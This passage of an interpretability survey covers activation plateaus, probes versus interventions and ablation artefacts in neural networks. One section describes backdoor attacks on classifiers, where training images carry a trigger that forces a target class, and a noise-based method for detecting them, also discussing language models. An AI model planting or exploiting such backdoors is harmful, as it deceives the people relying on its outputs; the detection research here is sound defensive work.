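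The linear estimate also worked for some much larger perturbations. These came from 20 pairs of prompts, such as the one about Spain and the same question about France. Each perturbation was the difference between the pair's states at the last token, added to the first prompt's run. The estimated effect on "Paris" minus "Madrid" was usually close to the measured one. However, these perturbations were added just before the last of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, where few nonlinear steps remain. In early layers, the same kind of perturbation barely changed the answer, probably because attention had not yet brought the country's name to the last token.

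### Plateaus and boundaries

When the perturbation is in an early layer, the response often stays small at first and then rises sharply as the perturbation grows. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, described this pattern in GPT-2 and called the initial region an activation plateau. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, found that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the perturbation from the measurement.

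Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied plateaus by moving between two real states. They record the states a and b of two prompts at the last token after the first layer, then run the first prompt with a mixture in place of a. The response is

D(t) = ‖F(a + t(b − a)) − F(a)‖

where F returns the last layer's state and t runs from 0 to 1 in 50 steps. They divide D(t) by D(1), so every curve ends at 1.

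In Qwen2-0.5B, one pair of prompts is "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in" instead of "very". The curve for this pair is flat at first, jumps, and is flat again. For another pair, a sentence ending in "mist" or "dust", the curve is nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues infer that the first pair of states lies in different "stable regions" and the second pair lies in the same one. Because the curve is divided by D(1), it doesn't show how much the output changed, so a straight curve could describe a tiny change or a large one.

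A repeat of the experiment used 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts and models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Randomly initialised models gave almost straight curves, and the jump became steeper with more training and larger model size. Perturbing Qwen2-1.5B after layer 7 instead of layer 1 gave smoother curves that still had a clear jump.

The stable regions may simply reflect which token comes last, although they may also correspond to differences in meaning, as Janiak and colleagues suggest. In their results, the pairs whose slope never exceeded 1.2 (a straight curve has a slope of 1 everywhere) consistently ended in the same token, even when the sentences had nothing else in common, while those with slopes above 10 ended in different tokens. After a single layer, the state at the last position may still mostly represent the token itself.

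They also compared the stable regions with changes inside the network. In a network with ReLU units, each pattern of active and inactive units defines a region, called a polytope, in which the whole network is exactly linear. Qwen2's gates, which control how much each MLP neuron contributes, are smooth, but the signs of their inputs give a similar pattern. Between the start and end of a typical path, the inputs to hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign, but the output jumped only once.

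Janiak and colleagues conclude that stable regions are much larger than polytopes. The count of switched gates underestimates the number of boundaries on the path because it covers one layer and misses any gate that switches and then switches back. But it compares only the two ends of the path, so it does not show where the gates switched. If most of them switched during the jump, the flat stretches might contain few boundaries. Checking the gates at all 50 steps would show whether this happened.

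### What a derivative misses

A plateau can have a slope. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that the response before the jump grows roughly in proportion to the perturbation, with a slope that depends on the direction. A derivative at the starting point measures this slope, which is only weakly related to the distance to the boundary.

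As an example, suppose the response along a direction is

R(t) = 0.02t + sigmoid(40(t − b))

The first term is the slope of the plateau, and the second is a jump of height 1 at t = b. The table compares two directions that differ only in b.

| Boundary b | Slope at t = 0 | Linear estimate at t = 0.5 | Actual response at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0202 | 0.010 | 1.010 |
| 0.7 | 0.0200 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

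The slopes differ by about 1%, but the responses at t = 0.5 differ by a factor of almost 100. Adding more terms of the Taylor expansion does not help, because with b = 0.3 the series stops converging at about t = 0.31, just after the boundary. The researcher has to perturb the state far enough to cross the boundary, or at least take derivatives close to it.

The choice of downstream measure can also produce an apparent plateau. Giglemiani and colleagues found that the KL divergence between output distributions rises in a step-like curve even when they perturb the state just before the final matrix, where no later layers could dampen the change. KL divergence can rise slowly at first even when the logits change steadily. In a model with two possible words, if the difference between their logits moves steadily from 5 to −5, the KL divergence reaches only 1% of its final value after a quarter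 of the way and 13% after half. For this reason, both Giglemiani and colleagues and Janiak and colleagues mainly measure the distance between hidden states.

### States built from sparse-autoencoder features

Plateaus could help researchers find the features a model uses. According to the superposition hypothesis (unrelated to the superposition error above), a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Their directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so each active feature produces some interference along the others. If the model also computes with these features, theory predicts that later layers must suppress the interference while preserving the features. A plateau could indicate this error correction.

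Heimersheim and Mendel derived a test for sparse autoencoders. If the features an autoencoder finds, called latents, are the ones the model itself uses, then artificial states made by adding and removing a few latents should have plateaus around them too.

Giglemiani and colleagues tested synthetic states, made entirely of latents, in GPT-2 small. They first moved from real states towards several kinds of target and noted the step at which the response rose most steeply. Some targets were real states from other prompts, and others were random states with the same mean and covariance as real ones. The synthetic targets kept the strengths of the latents active in a real state but assigned them to different latents. These replacements were chosen at random, chosen to be active about as often as the originals, or chosen to also have similar angles between them.

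The table gives the average step at which the steepest rise occurs and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance from the results for real targets. The KS distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so 0 means they are identical. The first two columns use steps of fixed length. In the last column, each path has 100 equal steps, regardless of the distance to the target.

| Target | Steepest rise, fixed steps | KS, fixed steps | KS, relative steps |
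|---|---|---|---|
| Real state | 41.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Latents matched on frequency and angles | 43.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Latents matched on frequency | 49.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Random latents | 51.3 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Random state | 52.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 |

With fixed steps, the most carefully matched targets behaved almost like real ones. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that real states are more than a "bag" of latents and that the relations between latents matter. The results with relative steps weaken this conclusion, because targets made from randomly chosen latents behaved slightly more like real ones than the carefully matched targets did. Much of the apparent benefit of matching the angles came from the matched targets being closer to the starting point.

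Next, they started from each kind of state, moved towards random states and measured the distance at which the response passed a fixed threshold. This distance was longest for real states. It was no longer for the most carefully matched synthetic states than for random states, and it was shorter for synthetic states matched only on frequency. The prediction therefore failed for the synthetic states, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error accounted for little of the difference. This is evidence against treating any plausible combination of latents as a normal state. It is weaker evidence against the individual latents, since the ones combined may never occur together in practice.

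The conclusion of such tests depends heavily on the baseline. According to Giglemiani and colleagues, Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing a state with its autoencoder reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than a random change of the same length did. Lee and Heimersheim later compared the reconstruction errors with more realistic random changes and found that the errors were not unusually harmful.

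### Pure directions and mixtures

Sensitivity along a single direction is an uncertain sign of a feature, because some directions may have large effects for other reasons. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) compares two candidate directions with mixtures of them. If the model suppresses interference but preserves features, a perturbation along a mixture should have to be larger than one along either pure direction to leave the plateau.

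Adding a vector usually changes the length of a state as well as its direction. To keep the length fixed, they rotate the state a towards a perpendicular unit vector u:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u

For a = (10, 0) and u = (0, 1), rotating a toward u by 30° gives (8.66, 5), which still has length 10. They apply this rotation at the last token in an early layer, usually layer 2, and measure how far the state in the second-to-last layer moves. For each angle, they take the median distance over 30 short prompts. The plateau breaks at the smallest angle where this median passes half of the largest response that both pure directions can reach.

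Their main candidates are contrastive directions, the average differences between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 of these, for concepts such as wealth, tense and sentiment and for natural and programming languages, and kept the 318 pairs of directions that were nearly perpendicular.

For each mixture, let x and y be the amounts of the two directions at the point where the plateau breaks, each divided by the amount needed when that direction is used alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fit the curve

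xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

With p = 2 the curve is a circle in these units, so every mixture breaks the plateau at the same size as a pure direction. As p increases, the curve bulges towards a square. An equal mixture has to be larger than a pure direction by a factor of

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

This is 1 for p = 2, about 1.12 for p = 3, and about 1.41 in the limit of large p, where the shape is a square and each direction has its own independent threshold.

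The table below gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. MELBO searches for directions with the largest downstream effect. The PCA directions are those along which ordinary states vary most, and the random differences are averages of differences between unrelated prompts. The last column is the formula above applied to the median.

| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra size of an equal mixture |
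|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Autoencoder latents | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| PCA | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |

The candidate features stand out from the baselines, but the effect is small. The random differences are the strictest baseline because, like the contrastive directions, they come from real states, and they lack only a shared concept. The difference was also robust. For contrastive directions, mean p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the layers, threshold, downstream measure or source of prompts, added the perturbation instead of rotating, or tested five other models. Gradually rotating the directions towards random ones lowered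 p from about 2.4 to 2.0.

In their explanation, p = 2 means that the response depends on the squares of the components, which makes it a quadratic form. A quadratic form has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the state has dimensions, so it can't make a larger number of feature directions all more sensitive than their mixtures. A linear response is a special case, because the squared length of Jd is a quadratic form. A value of p above 2 would therefore require nonlinear processing that depends on the direction, as error correction predicts.

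Their curve assumes that the two directions do not interact. If the network is linear but the two downstream changes point slightly against each other, with a cosine similarity of −0.09, they partly cancel in a mixture. The mixture then has to be about 5% larger to compensate, as it would with p = 2.3. This would explain the results only if such cancellation were common among contrastive pairs and absent from the random differences. The mixtures combine only positive amounts of each direction, so repeating the test with one direction reversed would be a simple check.

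The results for latents are compatible with those of Giglemiani and colleagues, who asked whether whole states built from latents have plateaus around them, whereas Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim started from real states in a different model and used the directions of its 33 most active latents. The results for Gemma conflict more clearly. Janiak and colleagues describe it as a notable exception to the pattern of stable regions, but the rotation experiments found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B. The cause is unclear because the two groups measured plateaus differently and may have used different versions of the model.

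Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked the method on known features, using a small network that removes noise from its input and has 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons. The true feature directions gave p between 3 and 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6, so the values in language models could come from imperfect estimates of strongly protected features. The comparison is loose because the small network has fixed random weights with only two adjustable scales, and its activation function, tanh³, is itself flat near zero.

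Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus might reflect general robustness or a tendency of later layers to pull unusual states back towards normal ones. In preliminary experiments, they also searched for directions with the highest p and found directions that did not otherwise behave like features, so a high p alone cannot identify a feature.

### Very large noise

Ren and colleagues found that their image classifiers ignored the input picture at the largest noise scales, and they prove that this must happen in networks with ReLU units. They use the output that remains to look for traces of a model's training.

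Their method, APEX, adds Gaussian noise of scale σ after every activation function. Because multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, the last hidden state splits into two parts:

state = σv + r

The vector v comes from passing the noise alone through the weights. The remainder r contains the effects of the input and the bias terms, and its size has a limit that does not depend on σ. For a given sample of noise, let δ be the lead of the top class over the second in the logits that v produces, and let C be the most that r and the final bias terms can contribute to any logit. The top class wins for every input once

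σ > 2C/δ

With C = 10 and δ = 0.5, this happens at σ = 40. A new noise sample can make a different class win, so repeated runs give a distribution over classes that depends on the weights and the type of noise but not on the picture.

Ren and colleagues examined this distribution in backdoored image classifiers. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding training images that contain a trigger, such as a small pattern, and labelling them as a target class. The trained model classifies ordinary images normally but assigns the target class to any image with the trigger.

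Across five kinds of attack and three combinations of architecture and dataset, adding large noise to the activations made backdoored convolutional networks predict the target class in the vast majority of runs, although no image contained the trigger. Models without a backdoor spread their predictions over many classes. Large noise in the input also made predictions independent of the image, but did not favour the target class. Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise gave nearly the same distributions of predictions when added to the activations.

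Smaller noise preserves information about individual pictures. Ren and colleagues define a picture's escape noise as the smallest σ at which the model picks its original class in at most half of the runs. Pictures that a model had to memorise had lower escape noise than typical ones. Average escape noise also fell as the share of random training labels rose. Noise in the inputs or the weights showed no consistent relationship of this kind.

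The large-noise distribution is the same for every picture, so it cannot show what a network has computed about the current one. It can reveal something about the weights, and the backdoor experiments are good evidence that it does. But large noise puts the network in a state far outside normal operation. A backdoored network's preference for the target class under noise does not reveal the trigger, and it does not describe the network's usual behaviour, since the network classifies ordinary pictures correctly.

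A concentrated distribution is not enough to identify a backdoor either. Large input noise tended to concentrate predictions on one class, and noise in a single early layer concentrated them more than noise in a single late one. The result depends on the comparison with clean models under the same noise, so the relevant sample size is the number of models, not the 1,000 noisy runs that Ren and colleagues usually made for each picture. Poisoning also adds training examples labelled with the target class. A clean model trained with equally many extra examples of that class, but no trigger, would show how much of the effect comes from the backdoor.

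All of these experiments used image classifiers, and the only transformer among them, DeiT, behaved differently. Its predictions partly concentrated on the target class as the noise increased, then spread out again at higher noise levels. The proof does not cover the normalisation layers in transformers, which rescale a noisy state and prevent it from growing with σ. The method would therefore need new tests on language models with known backdoors before their output under extreme noise could count as evidence of what training put into the weights.

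## Probes and interventions compared on the same states

The experiments with growing perturbations mostly measured how far a model's output moves, without a specific hypothesis about what the perturbed state encodes. A probe can supply one by giving the researcher a direction along which to edit the state.

### Agreement in Othello-GPT

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to predict legal next moves without being given the state of the board. They trained probes to read from its hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty. Small nonlinear probes did this well, while linear probes made many errors.

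To test whether the model used this board, the researchers adjusted the hidden state until the probe's output changed for one square, then let the forward pass finish. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even when that board could not arise in a real game. This is strong evidence that the model uses the board, because flipping one square makes particular moves legal and others illegal, and general damage to the state would not produce that pattern.

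In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found out why the linear probes had failed. The model mainly represents whether a piece belongs to the player about to move. If black is coded as +1 and white as −1, this is the product of the piece's colour and that player's colour. Recovering the piece's colour means multiplying by the player's colour again, which a linear probe cannot do. When they relabelled the squares as "mine" and "yours", linear probes worked, and adding the probes' directions to the state changed the predicted moves as expected. The model had a simple linear representation of the board, but a direction for "black" would have been a poor choice for both reading and editing it.

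### Single directions and whole states

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found much less agreement between probes and interventions in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly revising its hidden states. For each puzzle cell, HRM keeps a high-level state and a low-level state of 512 numbers each. In each of 16 steps, it updates the low-level state four times and the high-level state twice. Only the high-level state feeds the output.

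Linear probes on the final high-level state detected with 88.3% accuracy whether a Sudoku cell repeated a digit in its row, and with 95.7% accuracy whether the model's route through a maze was valid. Rodrigues and Kang then removed the probe directions from the states, which had about as little effect as removing random directions. They also removed features found by a sparse autoencoder, set whole states to zero, and patched in states from other puzzles, using 250 pairs. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

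| Intervention | Sudoku, correct cells | Maze, valid routes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove probe directions | near 0 | near 0 |
| Remove the 50 most active autoencoder features | −3.63 | −2.99 |
| Remove 50 random autoencoder features | −3.40 | −3.35 |
| Zero the high-level state at every step | −19.3 | −32.5 |
| Zero the low-level state at every step | −19.3 | −8.5 |
| Swap the high-level state at one step | about −60 to −67 | little effect until the last step, then −26 |
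| Swap the low-level state at one step | −2.3 at step 4, −0.1 at the last | −43 to −56 |

The Sudoku swaps lower accuracy so much because they replace the solution itself. After a swap at the last step, accuracy falls from 78.3% to 11.6%, close to the one cell in nine that two unrelated solutions would share by chance. The high-level state evidently holds the solution, but this result doesn't show whether the model uses a signal for repeated digits.

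Swapping a state also replaces information rather than only removing it. In the mazes, zeroing the low-level state at a single step lowered the score by at most 4.5 points, while swapping it lowered the score by at least 43. The model receives the maze again at every low-level update, so it can probably rebuild a missing route, whereas a swapped state gives it a wrong one. It is therefore fairer to compare removing a direction with zeroing a state than with swapping one, and the difference in effect is then often much smaller.

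Some of the probes may also have found directions that carry almost no information, and removing such a direction should have no effect. In unmodified runs, 92.4% of the model's maze routes were valid. Unless the test set contained equal numbers of valid and invalid routes, a probe that always predicted "valid" would have scored about 92%, the same as the probe on the low-level state (92.1%). Similarly, the probe for whether a Sudoku digit was correct scored 82.5%, while the model got about 82% of the digits right.

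Probes and swaps largely agree in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. Swapping layer-20 states just before a language model mentioned a candidate answer changed the next mention in 70% of cases and hardly affected the final answer. Probes on the same layer, placed before the first mention of a wrong candidate, read the next mention with 90.6% accuracy and the final answer with 21.2%, close to the chance level of 18.6%. In the controls, a state from a random position in the same text produced the donor's candidate in only 8.6% of cases, and noise of the same size as the swap left the original mention unchanged in 99.0%.

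The probe results conflict with those from gradient steering. The researchers pushed the layer-20 state in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for a chosen candidate, by 40% of the state's length. To check the procedure, they applied the same push at the slot where the model writes its answer. This should have changed the answer, but it did so in none of 400 cases. At mentions of wrong candidates, the push changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases.

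Because the check failed, they call the steering result uninterpretable and draw no causal conclusion from it. They ran the swap afterwards as an exploratory experiment. They note that its success is largely expected, since the full state just before a word must contain what the later layers need to produce that word. The probe results also depend on the setting. With a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was much easier to read than the next mention.

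### Readable features with almost no effect

Pythia-70M, a small language model, can recite well-known texts such as the MIT software licence. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, looked for a general sign of memorisation in its hidden states. A probe trained to separate the licence from a paraphrase could succeed by recognising words, so they trained theirs on several memorised texts and their paraphrases, then tested it on a text it had not seen. They compared its accuracy with that of a second probe, which separated two sets of paraphrases that the model had not memorised. The first probe's accuracy exceeded the second's by the most, 0.643, after the fourth of the model's six layers.

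Removing the probe's direction at that depth reduced the difference to 0.161, but the model kept reciting. The average log-probability per token fell by 0.053 to 0.116 for the seven memorised texts, making each token about 5% to 11% less likely. For other text it fell by 0.025, making each token about 2.5% less likely. Rupa and Andy conclude that the direction that reveals memorisation is separate from the mechanism that produces recitation. The separation may not be complete, since log-probability fell two to five times as much for the memorised texts as for other text.

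Another of their experiments complicates this conclusion. They trained the model to remove the difference between memorised texts and paraphrases along the probe's direction at all six depths, refitting the probe as they went. This lowered the log-probability of the memorised texts by 3.25 per token. Training can alter much more than the direction it targets, so the result does not prove that recitation depends on that direction. But it does make the near-zero effect of a single removal less decisive.

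Changing the weights can also produce the opposite mismatch between probe and recall. In a small transformer that had memorised nine secrets, one published editing method cut the probability of recall from 0.978 to 0.00008, while the probe's accuracy stayed at 100%.

A null result is easier to interpret when the rest of the computation depends only on the edited state. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues studied such a case in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026). Their model, PolarBERT, processes simulated light signals from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. It condenses each event into 256 numbers, which are the only input to the direction head, a small output network that calculates where the neutrino came from.

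They trained sparse autoencoders on this summary and kept only features that tracked a physical property in new events and still tracked it when the events were matched on other properties. The best feature was active for bright events with few unreliable light pulses, and separated them from dim, noisy events with an AUROC of 0.911, or 0.79 in the hardest matched comparison.

Setting this feature to zero raised the average error in direction by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for unrelated features that were active about equally often. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues contrast this with replacing the whole summary with its average, which moves the prediction by 56.4°. That figure is not directly comparable, because a prediction can move a long way without its average error changing. But the figures for this feature and the unrelated ones both measure the change in average error, so they can be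 compared. Writing values typical of clean events into noisy ones also left the predicted direction unchanged.

Removing all 194 features that become less active as events get noisier also had no effect with three of the four autoencoders. With the fourth, it moved the prediction by about 10°, because the group included a feature that the autoencoder needed to reconstruct the summary at all.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained another output network on the same frozen summary to predict the size of the direction error. Removing the bright-event feature now raised the predicted error by roughly a third, far more than removing the control features did, and the result held with all four autoencoders. This showed that the intervention could detect a dependence where one existed. They conclude that whether a feature is used depends on the output network.

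Their comparison of training stages shows that some information was readable well before this second network existed. A linear probe predicted an event's total charge, a measure of its brightness, with an R² of 0.997 before the model had learned to predict directions and 0.960 afterwards. The original training included predicting total charge from the same summary, so the brightness information may be left over from that task.

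### Testing the explanations

A network may hold a second copy of the information an experimenter removes. In Pythia, part of the memorisation signature had reappeared by the sixth layer. HRM has even more opportunities to recover the information, because both of its states contain many of the probed variables and the puzzle's clues re-enter at every update. A probe may also read a copy that the network cannot use, as with the associations that Aquino-Michaels decoded from failed recurrent models. Copies are a less likely explanation in PolarBERT, because the direction head reads only the edited vector and removing whole families of related features made no difference.

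The probe may instead have found a good direction for reading the property but a bad one for editing it. Suppose a property y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two numbers in the hidden state are

x₁ = y + n₁ and x₂ = y + n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are independent Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 1 and 1/3. The best linear probe weights each number by the inverse of its noise variance, so its direction is (1, 9). Removing that direction leaves only the part of the state along (9, −1), from which a new probe can still read y with 81% accuracy. If the next layer reads x₁, it keeps 88% of its signal. Steering works badly too, because a step of length 1 along the probe's direction moves x₁ by only 0.11.

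The difference between the average states for y = 1 and y = −1 points along (1, 1). Removing that direction instead would erase all information about y, because the rest of the state, along (1, −1), contains only noise.

The real experiments show signs of this problem. Rupa and Andy had to remove four directions in succession before the accuracy of a refitted probe fell below 55%. Part of what their probe reads does not come from training, since a randomly initialised Pythia gave an average difference of 0.188 across layers, compared with 0.323 for the trained model.

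In HRM, the probes' directions depended partly on chance. When Rodrigues and Kang retrained the probes for Sudoku conflicts, the new directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.71 to the old ones. For five of nine maze properties, the similarity in the high-level state was between 0.02 and 0.19, although the probes scored 78% to 85%. The network could use at most one of several nearly perpendicular directions, so removing any one of them is a weak test.

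Nonlinear codes explain little of the Sudoku result, because MLP probes scored on average less than one point higher than linear ones. They are a more plausible explanation for the result on low-level maze state, where Rodrigues and Kang report gains of up to 17.4 points. However, Rodrigues and Kang say the gains were mainly in predicting whether the route connects start and goal, and the linear probe already scored 92.3% on that, so the gain there must be less than eight points.

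Rodrigues and Kang favour a distributed code, partly because removing the most active autoencoder features did no more damage than removing random ones. But each edit also replaces the state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which may cause most of the loss by itself. In the dictionary they analyse, 1,799 of the 2,048 features were active less than 0.1% of the time or never. Unless they drew the random features only from active ones, a typical set of 50 would include about six that were active more often. Removing so few should do little, yet accuracy fell by 3.40 points. Running the model on the reconstruction with no features removed would show how much of the loss comes from the reconstruction.

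The probe's form limits what the steering experiment can find. The probe compares a state with each candidate using only four linear combinations of the state's 2,560 numbers, so every steering vector lies in the same four-dimensional subspace, apart from the effect of normalisation. If the network uses dimensions outside this subspace to choose a candidate, swapping the whole state changes them but steering does not. The researchers list this as a possible explanation but have not tested it.

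Small edits may fail to change the output because later layers absorb them, as they do on an activation plateau. If a state's squared length were spread evenly over its 512 dimensions, removing one direction would move the state by about 4% of its length. Comparing the edit with a random one of the same size cannot rule out this explanation, because both may be too small to change the output even if the edited direction matters.

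Steering by 40% of the state's length is a much larger change, about the distance between two equally long states with a cosine similarity of 0.92. In that study, noise as large as the swap had almost no effect, so size alone was clearly not enough. But a larger change in the right direction might still have worked.

PolarBERT shows why derivatives alone are not enough evidence. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues calculated the direction head's Jacobian for many events and found an axis that accounted for 98% of the total sensitivity. But for the median event, the axis accounted for none of that event's sensitivity, because for most events the head barely responds to small changes in most directions. Their null result is convincing mainly because they also removed features completely and substituted values from other events.

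### An experiment that separates them

The studies change several things at once between the weak intervention and the strong one. A better design would use pairs of inputs that differ only in the property, such as the sentences with "boy" and "boys", and split the usual patch into two parts:

h(donor) − h = P(h(donor) − h) + (I − P)(h(donor) − h)

Here P projects onto the direction or directions the probe uses, and I is the identity matrix. The experimenter applies each part separately and then both together, at the same site, and records the same output each time. If the full patch has no effect, the site probably does not matter for this output. If the full patch has an effect but the probe's part does not, further tests can distinguish between the possible explanations.

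| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The network does not use the information | The probe's part has no effect at any reasonable size, although new probes now read the donor's value there and in later layers |
| Another copy takes over | An effect appears when the experimenter edits the other copy too, or stops later layers from restoring the original value |
| The probe found the wrong direction, or too few | A new linear probe still reads the original value, and the effect grows as P covers more directions |
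| The code is nonlinear | New linear probes fail, but a nonlinear probe still reads the original value |
| The perturbation is too small | An effect appears as the edit grows, at a smaller size than for random directions |

Very large edits create off-distribution states, so an effect that appears only with such edits is hard to interpret. The design also needs an edit known to work at the same site. The neutrino study used the second output network for this purpose, but the steering experiment failed its equivalent check.

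### Failed steering and response readout

The studies use responses to judge whether a direction matters to the network, whereas response readout would use them to infer the property of an individual input. These failures therefore don't show that response readout is better than direct readout. A direction that fails to steer is often a poor choice for response readout. If a perturbation along it leaves the output unchanged for every input, all the responses are zero and no reader can tell the inputs apart, even though the probe can.

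A failure to steer along a probe's direction does not count against response readout in general, because another perturbation might still reveal the stored value. In the earlier example with three numbers, changing h₃ revealed the product of h₁ and h₂ without changing either of them.

The large effects of whole-state swaps are not evidence in favour of the perturbation method, because a donor state that varies between inputs can itself supply the information that the response seems to reveal.

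PolarBERT would suit a direct comparison. A researcher could add the same vector to every event's summary, record how the predicted direction changes, and train a classifier to identify bright, clean events using only those changes. A probe trained on the same events would receive the 256 numbers in each unperturbed summary. Since the direction head receives only the summary, the classifier could outperform the probe only if the changes made the information easier to extract.

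## How interventions mislead, and the controls that show it

Researchers who use a network's response to a perturbation to learn about its ordinary computation make two assumptions, either of which can be wrong. The first is that the perturbed run works much like a normal one. The second is that the result is not an artifact of the perturbation or of how they chose it.

### States outside the normal range

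Setting an attention head's output to zero looks like a neutral way to remove it. But training never prepared the network for a missing head, and even the simplest later step can react. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced one such reaction to the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. A head that supports the right answer tends to point in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The divisor falls from S to S′, and every remaining contribution to the logits grows. The logit of the correct token changes by

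(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where DE is the head's direct effect, the amount that the head itself adds to this logit.

If the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.15, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.15, or about +0.05. A researcher who saw only this increase would conclude that the head opposed the right answer.

Rushing and Nanda observed such reversals in Pythia-160M, where the heads of the last layer feed only into the final normalisation, so no other component can react to their removal. They examined the 2% of tokens on which one of these heads had its largest direct effect. The normalisation's divisor shrank on all of these tokens when they set the head's output to zero, on 98.75% when they replaced it with the head's average output, and on 90.66% when they replaced it with the head's output on unrelated text (resample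 ablation).

One recommendation is to avoid zero ablation or to hold the normalisation divisor at its original value. Freezing the divisor removes the artefact caused by its changing, but it also pairs a state with a divisor that no input would produce. Running the ablation with the divisor both frozen and recomputed is more informative, because the difference measures how much the normalisation contributed. Another option is path patching, which changes a component's output only along chosen routes through the network. Unusual states also affect attention and MLPs, where no simple formula describes the error, so comparing several replacement values is useful there too.

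### Later layers that compensate

Other reactions hide a component's role instead of reversing it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and recorded how far the logit of the model's top answer fell.

Removing a layer should lower the top answer's logit by at least the layer's direct effect, since the later layers also lose an input. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two reactions together offset about 70% of the loss.

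Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3. A later component could produce this result by reacting to the removal in two ways, which have different implications.

| Explanation | Later component, normal run | Later component, head removed | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Erasure | −0.7 | 0 | −0.3 |

A backup component starts working only once the head is ablated, so the ablation understates what the head did in the normal run. With erasure, the later component was already cancelling most of the head's contribution in the normal run, and 0.3 is an accurate measure of the head's net contribution. To distinguish the two, the experimenter has to record the later component's direct effect in both the normal and ablated runs.

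Rushing and Nanda call both self-repair, and define it as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. In the example, this is −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7. They measured it for single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied enormously between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original effect. Normalisation alone offset around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values.

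Individual neurons also contributed to self-repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons responsible differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most active compensators on more than 16% of the tokens where self-repair was strongest. An experimenter therefore can't find the compensating neurons once and disable them for every prompt.

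It is unclear why networks compensate for damage they never encounter in use. An earlier suggestion was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without it. Rushing and Nanda favour the idea that each layer reduces the error left in the network's current estimate of the output. A later head would then reduce error that an earlier head left. This fits the known backup heads, but previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have backups.

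Rushing and Nanda point out that a search for a circuit only has to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components matter far more than the rest, so partial compensation will rarely hide them, although it may change how borderline ones are classified. *Causal Interventions*, a set of online notes, suggests removing a suspected backup together with the target. A single ablation can also overstate a component's own contribution, because it can break later components that depended on the missing output, so its effect is not always the lower bound that the notes describe.

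Variation between tokens may be a bigger problem for response readout than the average loss. If later layers compensate by different amounts, two inputs with the same stored value can produce different responses.

### A patch through a dormant pathway

Patching along a single direction can create an effect that patching the whole state does not. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network of three hidden units. To put numbers on it, let the input x be 1 or −1, and let

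h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, y = h₃ + 2h₂

The output y depends on x only through h₃. The unit h₁ also contains x but has no connection to the output. The unit h₂ has a strong connection to the output but is zero for every input, so its pathway is dormant.

An experimenter looks only at h₁ and h₂, and patches from a donor run with x = −1 into a run with x = 1. The donor state is (−1, 0) and the recipient state is (1, 0), so the difference is (−2, 0). Its component along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 is (−1, −1), and the remainder is (−1, 1).

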